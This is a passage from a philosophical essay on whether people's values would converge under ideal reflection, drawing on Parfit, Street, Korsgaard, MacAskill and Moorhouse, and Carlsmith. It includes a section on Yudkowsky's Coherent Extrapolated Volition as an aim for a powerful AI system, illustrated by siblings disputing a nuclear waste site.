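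Defenders can reply that people rarely need to compare every possible life. Lonnie-Plus needs only some medical knowledge to recommend water. More information usually improves advice, even if nobody could have all of it. This seems right, but it replaces the ideal adviser with a series of advisers, each better informed than the last, and two such series may still reach different conclusions.

David Velleman had raised another difficulty in 1988, about how to present the facts. A report could tell the citizen that a leak would poison one well in a thousand, give her a map with a red dot on each poisoned well, or describe one family's illness. All three can be accurate and vivid, yet each might leave her with a different desire. Brandt asked what she would want after vividly representing the facts, as though there were only one way to represent them. Even if she went through every presentation,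 she would still have to choose their order and how long to spend on each.

The best answer is probably to look for preferences that stay the same under every fair way of presenting the information. If the citizen favours Site B after seeing the map, the statistics and the family's story in any order, it hardly matters that there was no single correct way to inform her. She may not yet have a preference that reflection could reveal if her choice depends on the order.

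### Why trust the informed self?

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch challenged theories that define value by the responses people would have under ideal conditions. He compared value to the time on a clock. People ask someone who can see the clock clearly because it shows a certain time whatever anyone reads off it, and good eyesight helps a person get it right. Similarly, if some things are good independently of what anybody wants, it makes sense to consult people in good conditions for noticing them. But on these theories nothing is good independently of people's responses, so Enoch asked why the responses a person would have after ideal reflection should count for more than the ones she has now. He suspected that the idealisation served only to avoid embarrassing results.

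Sobel replied in 2009 that a desire is always a desire *for* something. Lonnie wants the milk because of what he thinks drinking it will be like. When he learns what it will do to him, his desire is for or against the actual drink instead of an imaginary one. Information therefore matters even if there is no independent value for him to detect.

Sobel's reply works well for information, but less well for the other conditions philosophers add, such as calm, empathy and consistency. A calm person and an angry one can know exactly the same things about a drink or a nuclear site, and nothing in the reply explains why the calm person's opinion should count for more. The philosopher Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be. It can correct a person who is wrong about what she would be getting, or it can settle a conflict between things she wants and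 already understands. The brother and sister need the second kind of help, because they have already read the same reports.

### If there is something to discover

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes. On this view, the brother and sister are like two surveyors who report different heights for the same mountain, so at least one of them is mistaken. People grow by discovering moral truths, and those who keep investigating should tend towards agreement.

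Derek Parfit predicted in 2011 that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He accepted that if people would still disagree deeply in those conditions, it would be hard to believe that they can recognise moral truths at all. As evidence for his prediction, he argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles. He had been more cautious in 1984, when he wrote that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage and that nobody could yet predict whether it would reach agreement as mathematics does.

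The three theories are weaker evidence than the image makes them seem, because the philosophers who developed them read each other's work and shared many assumptions. It may also be that no disagreement could count against the prediction, since whenever two careful people disagree, Parfit could say that something distorted one of their views. To avoid this, he would have to say what counts as a distortion before seeing who disagrees. For example, if the brother works for the company that owns Site A, that is a reason to discount his opinion whatever it turns out to be.

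Parfit also used an example to argue that facts and consistency are not enough to make a preference rational. He imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. The man would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild headache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and applies his preference consistently, but Parfit thought him plainly irrational.

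Sharon Street defended the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays in 2009, partly by asking for more detail about him. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, describes one version in which he books an agonizing operation for Tuesday, then regrets it when his preferences change at midnight. His earlier and later selves are then in conflict, and that conflict may be much of what seems wrong with him. If he instead stays calm about the pain all through Tuesday, he is much stranger, and it is harder to say what he has got wrong.

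The citizen might object that if her brother counts a poisoning in 2999 but ignores one in 3001, his cut-off seems as arbitrary as singling out Tuesdays. He can reply that ties between people weaken gradually as their societies have less in common. That is at least an ordinary kind of reason, so a realist has to argue that it is a bad one.

### If it depends on where one starts

Street, who used the accidental origins of our values to argue against realism, defends an alternative called *constructivism*. In her version, a judgment about what someone has reason to do is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments. People can still be mistaken, since they may hold a value that conflicts with nearly everything else they care about. But there is no further truth that their values as a whole must match, so people who start with different values may reason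 perfectly and still reach different conclusions.

Street accepts that, on her view, an imagined Caligula who wants only to make others suffer, knows all the facts and is perfectly consistent has reason to torture people. Everybody else has excellent reasons to stop him. Unlike him, real people with cruel desires nearly always have other values by which they could criticise those desires. *Subjectivism and moral authority* addresses the complaint that such views leave out a central feature of morality, its apparent authority even over people who don't care about it.

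The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard offers a way to keep that authority without independent moral facts. She argues that anyone who values anything must value her own humanity as the source of her reasons, and therefore everyone else's humanity as well. If her argument works, Caligula is inconsistent after all, and reflection would lead people to agree on at least some moral questions wherever they started. The weak point is the step from one's own humanity to everyone's, because Caligula could apparently treat his own as special without contradicting himself. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, defends a version of Street's view as more plausible than either Kantian constructivism or realism.

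The brother and sister are a harder case for constructivists than Caligula. They started with the same rule but took it in different directions. If the rest of their values don't favour either direction, each could equally well have ended where the other did. The constructivist would then have to say that neither new rule is more correct than the other, even for the person who holds it.

### How far present agreement goes

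People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that this agreement is a poor guide to whether reflection would lead people to the same views. Health helps people to achieve almost any aim, so those who value pleasure and those who value getting what they want can both support hospitals. Once there is little disease left to cure, they may want very different things. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

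This comparison assumes that nothing draws people together as they reflect, and realists and constructivists dispute whether anything does. Suppose two people start with identical views, and each argument they hear moves each of them one step in a random direction, independently of the other. After ten arguments they will be about 4.5 steps apart on average (as a root mean square), and after 10,000 they will be about 141 steps apart. Now suppose that before each step, both also move a quarter of the way back towards the same point, as under the first rule of growth given earlier. They will then stay about two steps apart however many arguments they hear.

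History might show such a pull. Slavery has lost its defenders almost everywhere, and many countries have become more liberal as they have become richer. Forethought offers other explanations. Liberal values may have spread because of who won particular wars, or because they suit industrial economies. People also conform under pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president reported a revelation during a conflict with the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The trend itself is uncertain. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and reported in 2024 that values had moved further apart, especially between rich Western countries and the rest. None of this happened under anything like Parfit's ideal conditions, so it is weak evidence either way about where reflection would lead.

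MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that nearly everyone will converge on the right view and act on it, whichever theory of ethics is true. If realism is true, people may agree about what is right and still not do it, because the truth could be so alien that it doesn't motivate them. Some people would also prefer not to learn the truth. For example, someone who suspects that years of ethical reflection would stop him buying his partner a birthday present may choose not to reflect.

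If realism is false, there are too many "free parameters", or choices that neither facts nor logic can settle, to expect reflection to lead everyone to the same values. Even two people who want only to maximize happiness have to decide which of countless possible experiences are the happiest, including many that nobody has ever had. They also have to decide how to reflect, for example how much to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple principle.

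This argument is about reaching a nearly ideal future, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think requires almost exact agreement. Much less agreement would be enough for the repository. People who could never agree on what a perfect valley would contain can still agree that its water shouldn't be poisonous. But the brother and sister need to settle how much public money to spend on preventing this, and reflection may leave that kind of trade-off open.

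They could also bargain. If the brother cares mostly about present taxpayers and the sister mostly about the valley, she might support a tax cut he wants in return for his vote for B. Forethought is more hopeful about this kind of moral trade than about universal agreement, but warns that threats could spoil it, since someone who knows what others care about can threaten to damage it. The people of the year 12,000 also can't take part in the trade, so they have to rely on whoever already cares about them.

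### Deciding now or leaving it to later people

Moral intuitions about the remote future are the least tested. People learned to judge promises and injuries by living with the results, but nobody has made a choice and seen its results ten thousand years later. Realists and constructivists can both accept this, though it gives them different reasons for caution.

A realist should accept that her intuitions about the year 12,000 may be badly wrong, because they concern circumstances far from those she usually judges. People who have reflected for longer may see why. She therefore has a reason to keep options open, perhaps by choosing a repository from which later generations could retrieve the waste if they found their ancestors had overlooked something. She would also have some reason to trust those generations if they had reflected well and their views hadn't just drifted.

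On Street's view, later people may be better informed about the geology, but their values have no special authority for the citizen. If they come to care less about whoever lives downhill, she can't assume that they have discovered something. She might prefer to seal the site so well that nobody could easily undo her choice. But she may also value letting people run their own affairs, which would favour leaving them able to undo it. Her intuitions about remote people may conflict, and her other values may not resolve the conflict. The realist would tell her to keep looking for the answer, while the constructivist would allow that there may not be one yet.

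### The wish of a whole population

The idea that people's values would grow in good conditions can also apply to a whole population. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes the resulting values as the aim for an extremely powerful AI system. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it holds the diamond. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his *volition* is for B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

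Coherent extrapolated volition extends this to everybody. It is what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The first condition resembles Railton's adviser. The third draws on second-order preferences. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but wishes to be free of hatred, his volition doesn't include the murder. The last condition is there because people grow up among others, and someone who reflected alone in a padded cell would probably turn out differently.

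Yudkowsky doesn't assume that everyone would converge. He describes three ways in which extrapolation can go badly:

| Problem | What it means | How it could affect the citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The result is unpredictable | Small accidents in her reading decide whether she ends up favouring A or B |
| Muddle | The result contradicts itself | She would regret choosing A and would also regret choosing B |
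| Distance | The result is hard to explain to the present person | She ends up with a reason she couldn't now understand |

The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%, so this differs from a majority vote. Preventing something would also require less agreement than bringing about a particular future. Where people's later choices are unpredictable, the AI should leave their options open, and if the whole result proved too chaotic, the attempt should stop safely and visibly. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, adds that it is meant only for builders extremely confident they can give such a system a complicated aim.

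This caution answers some of the worries about free parameters. People who never agree on the ideal use of the valley might still agree strongly enough to rule out poisoning it. But the later statement counts only the wishes of people who exist now, so the strangers downhill matter only if present people would come to care about them. If most people would reflect as the brother did, those strangers would get little protection.

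### Who chooses how to reflect?

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, criticises the view that one should value what an idealised self would value, which had been something like his best guess about ethics. He contrasts people with a machine that has a single written goal. Engineers could give the machine more facts and intelligence without changing its goal. People have conflicting wants, so the values they end up with depend partly on the procedure used to make those wants consistent.

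A fully informed version of Carlsmith would need a far larger mind than any human has, perhaps a brain the size of a galaxy. This being might recommend filling the world with patterns of light among tiny mirrors, for reasons the present Carlsmith couldn't follow. He would prefer happy puppies, and he sees no obvious way to tell whether the being has found something precious or gone astray. Smaller changes raise the same question. An altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn her into an egoist would have to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it.

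One could try to specify the right way to reflect without consulting the person's own attitudes. Full information, which seems the natural requirement, isn't enough for her to settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. Requiring empathy or calm as well involves value judgments that also need defending.

She could choose the procedure herself, using the attitudes she has now. But she may be torn about how to reflect, just as she is torn about the repository. She may also choose badly, and it is unclear why her opinions about reflection should outrank her other values. If a method she trusts would make her give up caring about her family, she could reasonably conclude that the method is flawed.

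A person can't decide which kind of reflection is ideal by consulting the attitudes she would have after ideal reflection, because she would need to know which kind is ideal to find out what those attitudes are. The fact that a procedure leads people to approve of it isn't enough either, since brainwashing can do that too. Carlsmith also finds no natural place to stop extending the reflection. If ten copies of a person checked each step of her reasoning for a thousand years, one could always ask for a hundred copies and a million years.

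A partial solution is for a person to reflect in small steps, taking each one only if she approves of it beforehand. She would then never have to defer to a mind she couldn't understand. This guards against sudden corruption but not against path dependence, because the brother and sister could approve every step they took and their preferences could still steadily diverge.

It may also be enough for different ways of reflecting to agree on some things. Carlsmith accepts that hardly any plausible version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. The citizen could find that every fair way of reflecting leads her to give the people downhill some weight, though not always the same amount. She would then have good reason to give them some weight now.

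When different procedures for reflection would lead a person to different values, Carlsmith thinks she has to choose between them, and that her choice helps to create her values. He also says she could reject her ideal self even if every procedure led to the same one. This seems too strong when the ideal self can explain its reasons in terms she understands. If she finds no fault with those reasons and refuses anyway, it is hard to see what she is being true to. Carlsmith's view is more plausible when reflection leaves several options open.

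If the procedures don't converge, she could lose something by deferring to further reflection. Suppose she firmly cares about the people downhill and defers to a procedure that happens to end where her brother did. She will have given up what she cares about for a result that could easily have gone the other way. Some people would say she should defer anyway, because she will be glad she did if the procedures converge and will have lost nothing if they don't, but this overlooks that loss. Deferring makes more sense for someone who is still undecided.

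If the citizen commits to one rule at such a point, the change isn't drift, but other refinements may also be possible. Her brother can refine the same old rule by a standard they both accept and still vote for the other site.
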